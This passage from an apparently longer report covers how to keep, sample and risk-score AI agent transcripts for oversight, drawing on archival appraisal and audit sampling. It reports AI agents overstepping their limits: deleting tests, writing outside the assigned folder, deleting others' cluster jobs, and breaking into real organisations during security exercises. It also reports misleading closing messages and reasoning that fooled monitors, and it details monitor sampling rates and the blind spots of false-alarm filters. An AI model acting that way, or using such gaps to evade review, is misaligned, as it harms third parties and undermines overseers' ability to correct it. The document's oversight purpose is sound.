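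Even so, thickness alone would have been a bad rule. Only about 4% of the files had more than one section, so although only a small share of the thin files had a medium or high rating, they made up roughly two-thirds of all the files that did. In the terms used for monitors, keeping only the thick files would have had a precision of about 50% and a recall of about a third.

The archivists also tried to determine whether headquarters files could replace field files. They identified 968 headquarters files with a counterpart in one of the seven field offices, but could find fewer than 200 of the counterparts because the offices had already destroyed so many files. Both files received the same rating in 60% of the pairs, and headquarters files did slightly better in the rest. This gives the FBI's assurance some support, but field files more often held interview notes and surveillance logs, and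 the archivists could not rate the field files that had been destroyed.

The final plan combined nearly all the methods described above. It kept every headquarters file in some classifications and samples of 1,500 to 5,000 in others. For the least promising classifications, it kept at most 500 files to show how the FBI worked. It also kept files with more than one section and about 4,000 exceptional cases listed by scholars and the archivists themselves. It set out twelve criteria for finding more. In total, the plan kept about 50,000 of some 300,000 cubic feet of paper. The National Archives and Records Service estimated that federal agencies generally kept a share six or seven times smaller. The court accepted the resulting schedule in September 1986, according to the National Archives.

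Ham, in *Reviews* (1982), welcomed the method but doubted that many archives could afford it. The project cost more than $500,000, compared with about $65,000 in Massachusetts. Ham also expected arguments over the twelve criteria, which might miss exceptional cases. Ham suspected that the plan kept samples from worthless classifications partly to placate people who wanted everything saved. The method also couldn't represent papers that never received a number, because it sampled only numbered files. FBI agents, for example, had requested permission for illegal break-ins in memos labelled "Do Not File", which were meant to stay out of the numbered system.

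### Capstone

In 2013 the US National Archives offered federal agencies Capstone, a rule for keeping email that required much less work. Until then, officials were supposed to decide message by message what to file, and many did not. Under Capstone, an agency lists the positions whose holders make or shape its most important decisions, such as its head, the deputies and their main advisers. It keeps these officials' email permanently, except for personal messages and other material it may remove, and deletes everyone else's after a fixed number of years. The Archives later extended the approach to chat and text messages.

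Capstone resembles macro-appraisal in that the agency judges posts rather than individual messages. Cook had already recommended a version of it for paper records, in which the Canadian archives would keep the personnel files of civil servants who reached the rank of director. He also acknowledged that an archive that keeps the army files only of people who became a major or higher may lose the file of a private who later wins the Nobel Prize for literature. Steinwall cites a related complaint by the business historian JoAnne Yates, that archivists who keep only top officials' papers save just the tip of the iceberg. At the FBI, keeping only headquarters files would have missed most of the surveillance logs, which were held lower in the hierarchy.

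Agents have no rank, but they have permissions, which are a better guide to which transcripts to keep than a job title would be. An agent called "documentation helper", for example, may hold a credential that lets it change the live website. The rule also has to cover sub-agents. In the incident of the deleted cluster jobs, a sub-agent did the damage, so a rule that kept only main agents' transcripts would have lost the record of it. If any agent in a run can do something dangerous, the company should keep the transcripts of all the agents in that run.

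### One company's transcripts in five classes

Suppose the company with the faulty login page sells goods online and has 40,000 agent runs a month. A support agent that answers questions about orders handles most of them. Others come from coding agents, an agent that issues refunds and one that writes up meetings. The company could sort the transcripts as follows, placing each in the first class that fits.

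| Class | Rule | Transcripts | Reason for keeping or deleting |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Random sample | One run in 40, from all 40,000 | 1,000 | Shows what ordinary runs are like, even if every other rule rests on a wrong guess |
| High authority | Any agent in the run could move money, change the live site or billing code, or grant permissions | 3,120 | Errors here can do the most harm |
| Exceptional runs | The run led to a complaint, an incident, a confirmed alert or a change of rules | 280 | People are most likely to ask about these |
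| Unusually long runs | The longest 4% of each agent's remaining runs, by number of tool calls | 1,424 | Length may be a sign of trouble that nobody has noticed |
| Everything else | No other rule applies | 34,176 | Full text for a limited period, then metadata only |

The first four classes contain 5,824 transcripts, or just under 15% of the total. The numbers are invented, and a real company would adjust them after reading some of the results.

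The company has to draw the random sample before it applies the other rules. If it sampled only the transcripts those rules didn't select, it would learn only about routine runs. Cook gives the same advice for paper files and adds that a file must stay in the sample even if it is also exceptional. An archivist can mark the overlap with a cross-reference in the catalogue, and the company can use a tag. The company should also record the sampling rate each month. Cook's example is a growing series from which an archive draws first one file in 100, then one in 200 and eventually one in 1,000. Anyone who pools the three samples without correcting for the rates will give the earlier files too much weight.

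Whether a run belongs in the high-authority class depends on what the agent could do, not on what someone asked it to do. The task in the login run was a small repair to a login page, so a company that sorted runs by task would put the run in the last class. But the agent could write to the billing folder, which puts the run in the high-authority class. This rule takes more storage, because runs by every coding agent with the same loose permissions go there too. The company can shrink the class by tightening the permissions, which would be a good idea anyway.

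None of the other rules would reliably have saved the transcript. The run was short, and nobody complained until the billing system broke two months later. The transcript had a 1 in 40 chance of being in the random sample. The company would probably have deleted the text before anyone asked for it under a rule based on tasks.

For exceptional runs, the company can adapt the National Archives' criteria. A run would count as a precedent if it led engineers to change the agent's instructions or permissions. The criteria for litigation and press attention apply unchanged, and a run described in the company's published safety report corresponds to a case in an agency's annual report. Someone has to label the run when the event happens. For example, an engineer who removes an agent's access because of one bad run should tag that run the same day, because in six months few people will remember which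 one it was. The queue where monitors send doubtful runs to a person would be the equivalent of the Pension Appeal Board.

The rule for long runs is the least certain of the five. Paper files grew thick mainly because more people took an interest in the case, but an agent's run may be long because the task was large or because the agent tried the same broken download 360 times. Counting tool calls is better than counting words, since a single large file can fill most of a transcript. Each agent also needs its own threshold, as fifty calls may be normal for a coding agent and very unusual for one that writes up meetings. The company could test the rule as the FBI team did, by having people rate a random set of transcripts and checking whether the long ones score higher. Even if they do, the FBI result suggests that most of the valuable transcripts might be short.

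### Where the analogy fails

Archivists usually appraise records after their creators have finished with them. Under the 1981 plan, most permanent FBI files would have moved to the National Archives fifty years after the case closed. In 2000 the two agencies agreed on twenty-five years instead. By then, it is fairly clear which cases mattered. A company that deletes transcripts after thirty days has to judge them before most of the consequences are known. Cook noticed a mild version of this problem in archives, which had usually destroyed the routine files on people long before those people became famous.

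Because time is short, rules that a company can apply at once are preferable. The company knows an agent's permissions before the run starts and can count tool calls when it ends, but it may not know for months whether the run was exceptional. The exceptional class therefore needs a holding period, as in retroactive sampling, so that the company can still move a transcript into it after a late complaint.

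Cook also thought that sampling worked best on a closed series, in which the files are complete, numbered and similar. Agent transcripts keep arriving, and a new model or new instructions can suddenly change their character. The company should review its classes whenever it makes such a change, and could keep more of the first runs afterward.

By the time researchers read an archive's files, the people in them are often dead, or at least the matter is long closed. Transcripts, however, hold personal data about living customers, some of whom never dealt with the agent. The random sample is especially awkward because it keeps the details of people whose runs gave no cause for concern. Cook advised against listing the names in sampled case files, since researchers should use such files only as a group. A company that measures how its agents behave doesn't need to search its sample by customer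 either, so it can replace the names with codes. How long it may keep each class of transcript depends partly on the law.

A national archive is also formally separate from the offices whose records it appraises. In an AI company, the people who choose what to delete usually work for the organisation that the transcripts might embarrass. The FBI case shows that separation does little good if the archivists rely on the agency's own description of its files. It also shows a fairly easy remedy. An outside evaluator could draw its own list of run numbers from each class, including the last class, and give it to the company on the morning of the visit, while the full text still exists.

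## What a random sample of transcripts can show

When an outside evaluator draws run numbers by lot, or a company sets aside one run in 40 at random, the few transcripts they read can represent all the others, including in ways nobody thought to look for. How much the sample can show depends mainly on how many transcripts people read and how rare the problem is, and it often shows little about rare problems.

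### Drawing the sample

A sample is random if a chance procedure picks it and every run in the sampling frame has a known chance of selection greater than zero, called its inclusion probability. When the login company draws 1,000 of its 40,000 monthly runs with equal chances, each run's inclusion probability is 2.5%.

Financial auditors follow formal standards on sampling, and the main ones are similar. ISA 530 is the international standard, and Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes a national edition, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Most other American audits come under AU-C 530, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants explains in *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (AICPA, 2017). In August 2026 the IAASB, the international board that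 writes the ISAs, proposed changes to three related standards in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, but not to ISA 530.

Under AU-C 530, an auditor has to expect the sample to be representative. According to the AICPA's guide, whether a sample is representative depends on how the auditor selected it, not on its size. Representativeness also applies to the sample as a whole, so a single odd item does not make a sample unrepresentative.

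Auditors may also select items haphazardly, meaning without a system or random numbers. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large firms and found that five allowed this. It points out that a spreadsheet can easily draw a random sample, and that there is some evidence that people struggle to avoid bias when they choose by hand. A reviewer who scrolls through a list of transcripts and clicks on a few will probably pick too many short ones.

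A random sample can't include a run that is missing from the list it is drawn from. The PCAOB warns that auditors will never find unrecorded sales by sampling the recorded ones, and suggests starting from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents. A company can do the same by sampling jobs from a computing cluster's log, or from its bills for model use, and then looking for the matching transcripts. Such a sample could have led a reviewer to the Anthropic employee whose agents deleted other people's cluster jobs, even though Anthropic had no transcripts from that employee.

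A random sample may include a run whose transcript is missing. The archivists who appraised the FBI's files replaced a missing file with a neighbouring one. Under the FRC's stricter standard, an auditor who cannot test an item because its paperwork is lost, and who has no suitable alternative test, must count it as a failure. The auditor may substitute another item only if the test doesn't apply, as with a properly cancelled cheque. The stricter rule suits transcripts better because someone may have had a reason to delete the missing one.

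### Tolerable rate, expected rate and sampling risk

Auditors often sample to check whether staff follow a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. A payment without approval is a deviation. The tolerable rate is the highest rate of deviations at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The expected rate is the auditor's estimate of the actual rate, made before the main sample. It may come from knowledge of the business or a small trial sample.

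Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than from testing every item in the same way. An unlucky sample can make a control look better or worse than it is. Auditors worry more about overrating a control, because underrating one usually just leads to extra work that corrects the mistake.

The PCAOB gives an example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. An auditor who tests 60 items and finds no deviations may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). If the auditor finds two deviations, they may decide that the risk is too high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time.

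The expected rate matters because an agent that performs well enough can still fail a check based on a small sample. Suppose the login company will tolerate wrong delivery dates in 1% of its support agent's runs. If it passes the agent only when the sample contains no wrong dates, it has to read 299 transcripts to keep the risk of wrongly passing the agent below 5%. But if the true rate is 0.5%, the agent has only about a 22% chance of passing. Reading 773 transcripts and allowing up to three wrong dates also keeps the risk of wrongly passing the agent below 5%, and raises its chance of passing at the 0.5% rate to about 46%.

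Large audit firms usually plan for no deviations when they test controls. Christensen and colleagues calculate that the firms' policies lead to samples of between 22 and 59 items. A company with few reviewers could manage samples that small, but they are based on tolerable deviation rates of 5% to 10%. Those rates may be reasonable for missing approvals, because a payment without a signature is often proper, but a 5% rate of agents breaking into other people's computers would be unacceptable.

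Auditors can also accept weaker evidence from a sample when they have other evidence. An appendix to the PCAOB's standard expresses this as a product:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk of missing a serious error. IR is the risk that an error arises, CR is the risk that the organisation's controls fail to stop it, AP is the risk that the auditor's other checks miss it, and TD is the risk that the sample misses it. If IR is 100%, CR 50% and AP 30%, TD can be as high as 33% while AR stays at 5%. Accepting a TD of 33% would cut the sample for the 1% tolerable rate above from 299 transcripts to about 110.

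A company can put its monitor in place of the auditor's other checks in this calculation only if the monitor and the human reviewers fail independently. The recorded reasoning that misled some of Anthropic's monitors about the Mythos 5 attack might mislead a human reader too. Until a company has tested whether its reviewers catch what its monitor misses, it would do better to size the sample as if it had no monitor.

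### A sample with no problems in it

People who read transcripts looking for a rare problem usually find nothing. This puts an upper limit on how common the problem can be, but doesn't prove that it is absent.

Suppose a share *p* of all transcripts contains the problem. The chance that one randomly chosen transcript is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen just 5% of the time:

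(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Transcripts read, none with the problem | 95% upper limit | 3/*n* | Bad runs this allows among 40,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1,181 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 397 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 120 |
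| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% | 12 |

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of transcripts, so its figures are slightly higher than they need to be when the sample is a large part of the whole. Someone who had read 10,000 of 40,000 transcripts could lower the last figure from 12 to 10.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out clean. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. The best estimate from a clean sample is still zero, and the limit shows how far above zero the true rate could plausibly be.

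The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* if the sample contains one bad transcript, and to about 6.3/*n* if it contains two. For a sample of 1,000, these limits are 0.47% and 0.63%.

The total number of transcripts hardly affects these percentages. The PCAOB likewise notes that population size has virtually no effect on the sample an auditor needs, unless the population is very small. This helps when measuring a rate, but a tiny percentage of a huge collection is still many transcripts. If Anthropic had read a random 1,000 of the roughly 481 million transcripts it searched in 2026 and found nothing wrong, there could still have been 1.4 million bad ones.

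### Errors in reading

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise the problem whenever they open a transcript that contains it. Auditors call the failure to do so, along with every other mistake that does not come from the draw, non-sampling risk. The FRC's examples include using the wrong test and misinterpreting the evidence. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can test every single transaction and still miss a serious error. (An amended version of the PCAOB's paragraph on this takes effect on 15 December 2026.)

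If reviewers recognise a share *s* of the bad transcripts they open, the upper limit has to be divided by *s*. A sample of 1,000 in which they find no bad transcripts gives a limit of about 0.6% if they catch half of the bad ones, and 0.37% if they catch 80%. For a reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message, *s* is zero for failures like the deleted tests in the login run, and that reviewer would miss them even after reading all 40,000 messages.

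A larger sample reduces sampling error, but not errors in reading the transcripts. Under the AICPA's definition, a monitor that reads every transcript is not sampling, so it has no sampling risk, but it can still misread any of them. A company that replaces 1,000 careful human readings with 40,000 error-prone machine readings may end up less well informed.

### Six runs among 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 runs of security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In six of those runs, or one in 23,501, Claude got into the systems of real organisations. Because Anthropic searched the whole set, we can calculate how likely a random sample would have been to include any of the six.

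For a random sample of *n* runs from a total of *N*, the chance of missing all six is very nearly (1 − *n*/*N*)⁶. A reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had a 95.8% chance of missing them all. The reviewer would most likely have reported no break-ins in the sample and an upper limit of 0.3% on the break-in rate. That limit would have been correct, but it would have allowed for up to about 420 break-ins across all the runs.

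To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, the reviewer would have needed to read about 55,400 transcripts, or 39% of the total:

1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.393, and 0.393 × 141,006 ≈ 55,400

Including all six with the same confidence would have taken about 139,800. By that point it would be simpler to read everything.

These figures assume that Anthropic's search found every break-in in the set, which did not include the January one.

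### Runs that fail together

The six runs came from three exercises. Four came from a single exercise in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company online, and attacked it instead. In those four runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The four runs shared a cause, so statisticians would call them a cluster. Clusters matter if reviewers choose whole exercises at random and read every run in each. This is a natural way to work, because a reviewer has to learn the rules of each exercise only once. But the six runs came from only three exercises. If the exercises were numerous and similar in size, a reviewer would have had to read about 63% of them for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. Choosing individual runs at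 random would have required reading about 39% of the runs for the same chance of including at least one of the six.

Anthropic did not publish the number of exercises, so a fuller comparison has to assume one, such as 1,000 exercises with 141 runs each. Reading every run in seven exercises would then take about as long as reading 1,000 random runs, but the chance of finding a break-in would be 2.1%, compared with 4.2% for the random runs. Reading one random run from each exercise would also have a 4.2% chance, but it would be slower because the reader would have to understand 1,000 sets of instructions.

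Reading one run from each exercise has another advantage, which that calculation leaves out. All three incidents depended on machines having internet access they should not have had. When a fault like this affects every run of an exercise, a single transcript may reveal it, even if the agent in that run did no harm. A reviewer might notice, for instance, that a supposedly isolated machine had loaded a public web page.

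Clusters can also make a clean sample look much more reassuring than it is. If all runs of an exercise always succeed or fail together, a reviewer who reads 50 runs from each of 20 exercises and finds no problems has learned about only 20 cases, despite opening 1,000 transcripts. The upper limit on the problem rate is then 13.9% of exercises, not 0.3% of runs. Real runs are rarely so alike, so the right limit will usually be somewhere between those figures. A company can get some idea of where by checking whether its known problems came from many tasks or just a few.

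In ordinary business use, the cluster may be a task that an agent repeats every night, one customer's account, or every run after a faulty update. Under the FRC's standard, an auditor who notices that several errors come from the same location or period may decide to test every item from that location or period. Likewise, a reviewer who finds one of the four Opus 4.7 runs should read all the other runs of that exercise. The reviewer should leave these additional transcripts out of the estimate of the overall rate, because they were not chosen at random.

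A single bad transcript in a random sample should rarely be dismissed as a one-off. The FRC's standard allows an auditor to treat an error that way only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error does not affect the rest of the population. Practice can be looser. Among the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed, one let the audit team decide without consulting anyone outside the team, though another never allowed errors to be dismissed this way.

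### Stratified samples

A simple random sample has roughly the same mix of runs as the frame, and in most companies most runs are routine. Of the login company's 40,000 monthly runs, 3,200 involve an agent with high authority, such as one that can move money. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 80 of these. If all 80 were clean, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous runs in this group would be 3.7%, or almost 120 runs a month.

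The company can do better by dividing the runs into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Auditors do this mainly to test fewer items, because a smaller sample can give the same assurance if the items in each group are fairly similar. They commonly group items by value and, for unpaid bills, by age.

If the company drew 500 transcripts from each of its two strata and found no problems, the limit for the high-authority runs would fall from 3.7% to about 0.6%. In exchange, the limit for the other 36,800 runs would rise from 0.33% to 0.6%, which most companies should find acceptable.

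Reviewers then have to scale up the results from each group separately. Suppose they find five bad runs among the 500 high-authority ones and one among the other 500. That gives an estimated 32 bad runs among all 3,200 high-authority runs and about 74 among the other 36,800, for a total of 106, or 0.26% of all runs. Dividing the six bad runs by the 1,000 reviewed would give 0.6%, more than twice as much.

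### Weighting by possible damage

Monetary-unit sampling goes further in the same direction. The auditor treats each dollar in an account as a separate unit, picks dollars at random, and examines the payment or invoice each one belongs to, so an item's chance of selection is proportional to its value. Christensen and colleagues found that this is the dominant statistical sampling method when large firms test the amounts in an account. Horgan, who compared several versions of the method, says it is popular because it directs effort to the items with the most room for overstatement.

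Suppose the login company's refund agent pays out $100,000 in 2,000 refunds over a month, and reviewers have time to check 100 of them. They pick a random dollar from the first $1,000, then check the refunds that contain that dollar and every thousandth dollar after it. A $20 refund has a 2% chance of selection, a $400 refund has a 40% chance, and a refund of $1,000 or more is always selected. If every refund they check is correct, they can put an upper limit of about $3,000 on the money paid out wrongly, assuming no error exceeds the refund itself. If every refund had an equal chance of selection, finding no errors would limit only the number of wrong refunds, and the few missed could be the largest.

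Most agents do not handle money, but the company can replace the dollars with a score for the damage a run could do. It might score each run by the most powerful permission held by any agent in it, including sub-agents. The table illustrates this for a sample of 1,000, using invented scores.

| Kind of run | Runs | Damage score | Chance of selection | Expected number in the sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
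| Answers customers or writes up meetings | 34,000 | 1 | 0.8% | 266 |
| Edits code, but not the live site or billing | 2,800 | 5 | 3.9% | 109 |
| Issues refunds | 2,000 | 10 | 7.8% | 156 |
| Can change the live site, billing code or permissions | 1,200 | 50 | 39% | 469 |

The scores add up to 128,000, so each point gives a run a 1,000 in 128,000 chance of selection. The login run would have had a 39% chance because its agent could write to the billing folder. If every run had the same chance, that chance would have been 2.5%.

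The company can still estimate how many bad runs there are overall if it divides each bad transcript by its inclusion probability:

estimated number of bad runs = Σ 1/πᵢ

where πᵢ is the inclusion probability of bad transcript *i*, and the sum covers all the bad transcripts in the sample. A bad run by the meeting agent counts as 128 runs, and one by an agent with access to the live site counts as about 2.6. The estimate for ordinary runs becomes jumpier as a result, since a single bad transcript among them adds 128 to the total.

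A damage score is somebody's judgement, unlike a dollar amount, which is recorded in the accounts. Poor scores waste reviewers' time but do not bias the estimate, as long as the company knows each run's chance of selection and never sets it at zero. However, a score that is too low makes reviewers more likely to miss a dangerous run. Monetary-unit sampling has the same weakness with undervalued items, because an invoice entered at a tenth of its true amount has only a tenth of the chance of being selected. Giving every run a minimum chance of selection offers some protection against such mistakes.

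### Rates, trends and single disasters

Random samples work best for measuring fairly common behaviour. If 100 of 1,000 random transcripts contain a misleading closing message, the true rate is very likely between about 8% and 12%. That is precise enough for most decisions about whether to retrain an agent or rewrite its instructions. Complaints and monitor alerts can't provide this estimate, however many are collected.

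Samples can also show whether behaviour is changing, but small changes are hard to detect. If the true rate of bad transcripts is 1%, a monthly sample of 1,000 will usually contain between 4 and 16 of them. At 2%, it will usually contain between 11 and 29. A month with 14 could therefore come from either rate, and the company might need several months of samples to confirm that the problem had doubled. A rise from 5% to 10% would be obvious in the first month's sample. The company also needs to keep its definition of a bad transcript the same and sample runs from the whole period. A clean sample from before a model update gives little assurance about the weeks after it.

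Perhaps the best argument for reading transcripts at random is that nobody has to guess what will go wrong. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given kind of failure that affects 1% of runs, even a kind that no monitor looks for. The automated scores missed the change of direction in the Claude agents' shared notebook, but it spread from run to run, so someone who had read even a few random transcripts on the second day might well have noticed it. This requires readers to watch for things that are not on their checklist.

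Random sampling is very unlikely to catch a single disastrous run. One run among 40,000 has a 2.5% chance of being in a sample of 1,000, and a sample ten times as large raises that only to 25%. If one such run occurred every month, and the company read 1,000 of each month's 40,000 transcripts, it would have a 26% chance of catching at least one in a year. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and to sample only from the rest. A company might similarly review every run in which an agent granted itself new permissions.

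If a monitor has already flagged some runs, reviewers have to divide their time between those and random ones. Finding no problems in the random sample doesn't justify leaving the flagged runs unread. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) records a similar worry among audit regulators, who feared that auditors whose software had flagged an inconvenient number of outliers might ignore them and go back to sampling. The regulators responded that auditors cannot "unsee" what they have seen.

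## Selecting transcripts by risk score

To have a good chance of finding one disastrous run among 40,000, a company has to guess which transcripts contain problems and have people read those first. It can give each transcript a risk score, a number or grade for how likely or how serious a problem is. People then read the transcripts, starting with the highest-risk ones, until they run out of time.

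Scoring usually takes several steps because the methods that judge transcripts best also use the most resources. Fixed rules use very few, so they can check every transcript. A language model then reads some or all of the transcripts and flags suspicious ones, a second stage discards flags that look like false alarms, and people review a ranked queue with summaries. If one step drops a bad transcript, later steps can't recover it.

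### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a piece of ordinary code that looks for a pattern, such as an error message or a command that deletes files. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, it first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million for a model to read.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* advises engineers to set some checks before a task begins, such as how many lines an agent should change in an important module or which tools it has to call. The login company could flag every run where an agent deletes a file outside the folder named in its task. That rule would have flagged the login run within a second of its end, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

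Companies can also derive rules from old transcripts. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a system Huawei uses on its agent platform. The system collects the outputs of past steps, replaces details that change from run to run, such as dates and file paths, and groups outputs that are nearly identical. A language model reads a representative of each group and proposes rules that mark an output as a warning or an error. An output that matches no rule counts as fine. Applying the rules requires no further model calls.

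The rules did poorly on their own when Phan and colleagues tried them on 73 failed runs. In a set of general tasks, the rules marked at least one step in 25 of 44 runs (56.8%). In a set where agents served retail customers under a company's policies, they did so in only 9 of 29 (31.0%). An agent that cancels the wrong order gets a normal confirmation from the ordering system, so there is no error for a rule to match. Rules can also match errors in successful runs, since agents often hit an error, try again and succeed.

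Rules are good for enforcing clear prohibitions. But if a company lets a model read only the transcripts that its rules mark, it will miss many others worth reviewing, including most of those where an agent broke a policy without causing an error.

### Shortening long transcripts

Longer transcripts cost more for a model to read, and the model becomes less reliable at picking out details when the input is very long. Cutting transcripts off at a certain point would save money, but it could remove the consequences of a failure, which may appear hundreds of steps after its cause.

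LiteTrajEval shortens each transcript to 50,000 characters. The general-task runs averaged about 82,600 characters, and the longest had about 361,000. The program works through these steps:

1. It reserves space for the task and the final answer, and keeps every step's place in the order, its type and its input.
2. It rewrites bulky tool results, such as tables and logs, in a more compact format.
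3. Where an output repeats earlier text, it replaces the repetition with a short reference.
4. If the transcript is still too long, it trims the longest outputs that no rule has marked. It trims warnings only if that isn't enough, and errors last. Each output has a minimum length, which is greatest for errors.
5. Within an output that it has to trim, it keeps the passages that are most relevant to the task and that differ most from those it has already kept.

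If all of this fails, the program simply cuts the text at the limit.

In the login run, the 200 lines of login code would be among the first things to shrink. The engineer's instruction to stay in the login folder would remain because it is part of the task, and the command that deleted the test would remain because it is the input of a step. The model would still have both facts it needs, even though no rule had marked the deletion.

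LiteTrajEval then makes a single model call, which returns the steps where the run seems to have gone wrong, with an explanation and scores. In Phan and colleagues' tests with the small model GPT-5-mini, it returned at least one such step for 43 of the 44 general-task runs and 26 of the 29 retail runs. Among the general-task runs in which it found something, LiteTrajEval located 83% of the human-marked failures to within three steps, compared with 45% for AgentRx, a method that makes several model calls per run. On the retail runs, the figures were 82% for LiteTrajEval and 59% for AgentRx.

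The whole test cost $0.42 with LiteTrajEval and $2.46 with AgentRx. At those prices, the login company would pay about $230 a month to score all 40,000 of its runs with LiteTrajEval, or about $1,350 with AgentRx.

Because every run in the test had failed, the results don't measure false alarms. A model that flagged every run would have had a perfect detection rate. Before using such a tool to choose what people read, a company should try it on a few hundred ordinary runs and count how many it flags. The company should also score some transcripts at full length to learn what the shortening removes.

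### How much of its traffic Anthropic scores

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company monitors its internal agents. The company uses two monitors. One reads only the output of a single model call, including the reasoning. The other also reads the call's input, which normally contains the instructions and the earlier steps. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in April. According to rud.is, the monitor that reads inputs had moved to Opus 4.8 by August, but the sampling rates had not changed.

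| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share of calls |
|---|---|---:|
| Calls with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Output only | All |
| Other calls with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Calls in which an agent takes an action, from the most common agent programs | Input and output | 25% |
| Other calls with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
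| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02% |

In April the monitor that reads inputs also checked every call that the output-only monitor had flagged. The August report described the 0.02% rate as inconsistent. The rates apply to most, but not all, of Anthropic's staff.

The percentages apply to each call, so the monitor is more likely to read part of a long run than they suggest. In a run with ten calls, the chance that it reads at least one is 94% at the 25% rate, but only 2% at the 0.2% rate. Since each input repeats the earlier conversation, one late call can show the monitor most of the run. rud.is reports that about half of all text from the common agent programs eventually reaches the monitor that reads inputs, but also that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in August happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

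The output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read, and the monitor that reads inputs flagged 1%. An earlier version of the input-reading monitor, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, had flagged 0.3%. The newer version flagged about three times as much traffic but was only modestly better. It caught all five transcripts that staff had written for an internal exercise, where the earlier version had caught four, but only five of seven real transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk, where the earlier version had caught six.

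A 1% flag rate per call can lead to a much higher flag rate per run. If every call had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run of 554 calls, like the research run Pilditch and colleagues describe, would have a 99.6% chance of at least one. False alarms probably cluster in particular runs, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a company can't treat every run with a flagged call as suspicious. It has to combine the scores for each run, for example by counting the flagged calls or using only the highest score.

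### Removing false alarms and ranking the rest

Anthropic's second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, which removes 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads inputs. A model then summarises parts of each remaining transcript and summarises those summaries. The input monitor sends around 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Across both monitors, researchers read on the order of 50 transcripts a week.

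A filter that removes so much can easily remove real cases too. To test it, Anthropic planted the five transcripts from the internal exercise in one day's traffic, and four of them reached the end of the pipeline. With only five cases, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test for the output-only monitor. It also regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real cases the new ones lose.

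The filter has also removed real cases. In two incidents, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, unlike the deletion that Anthropic never logged, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage concentrates on the routes to catastrophe in its risk report, and says it would have liked to see these incidents too. The pipeline did bring up several of the most important dangerous actions during that model's use, as well as several cases of dishonesty that nobody had found any other way.

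OpenAI has published less about the steps in its pipeline but has given some totals. In March 2026, IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months. About 1,000 conversations led to moderate-severity alerts, which safety and security staff reviewed. Many of these conversations came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

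That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 transcripts, compared with Anthropic's one flag per 100 calls. The gap is little help in judging which company's agents behave better, because OpenAI's figure counts conversations above a certain severity, while Anthropic's counts single calls before any filtering. It is fairer to compare how many cases reach reviewers. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts come to about 45 a week, close to the 50 transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a company can always move its threshold until its reviewers can handle the queue, so a short queue is weak evidence that there was little to find.

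### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company has one million transcripts, 100 of which are bad. Its monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the others. A second stage then drops 95% of the flagged transcripts but keeps 80% of the bad ones among them.

| | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Total | Share that are bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
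| After the monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 72 | 432 | 504 | 14% |

The monitor sounds accurate, yet more than 99 of every 100 flags are false. The general formula for precision is

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *r* is recall, *p* is prevalence and *f* is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags. When *p* is tiny, a better *r* hardly helps. A monitor that caught all 100 bad transcripts would still have a precision of only 1%. Halving the false alarms to 0.5% would nearly double precision, to 1.8%.

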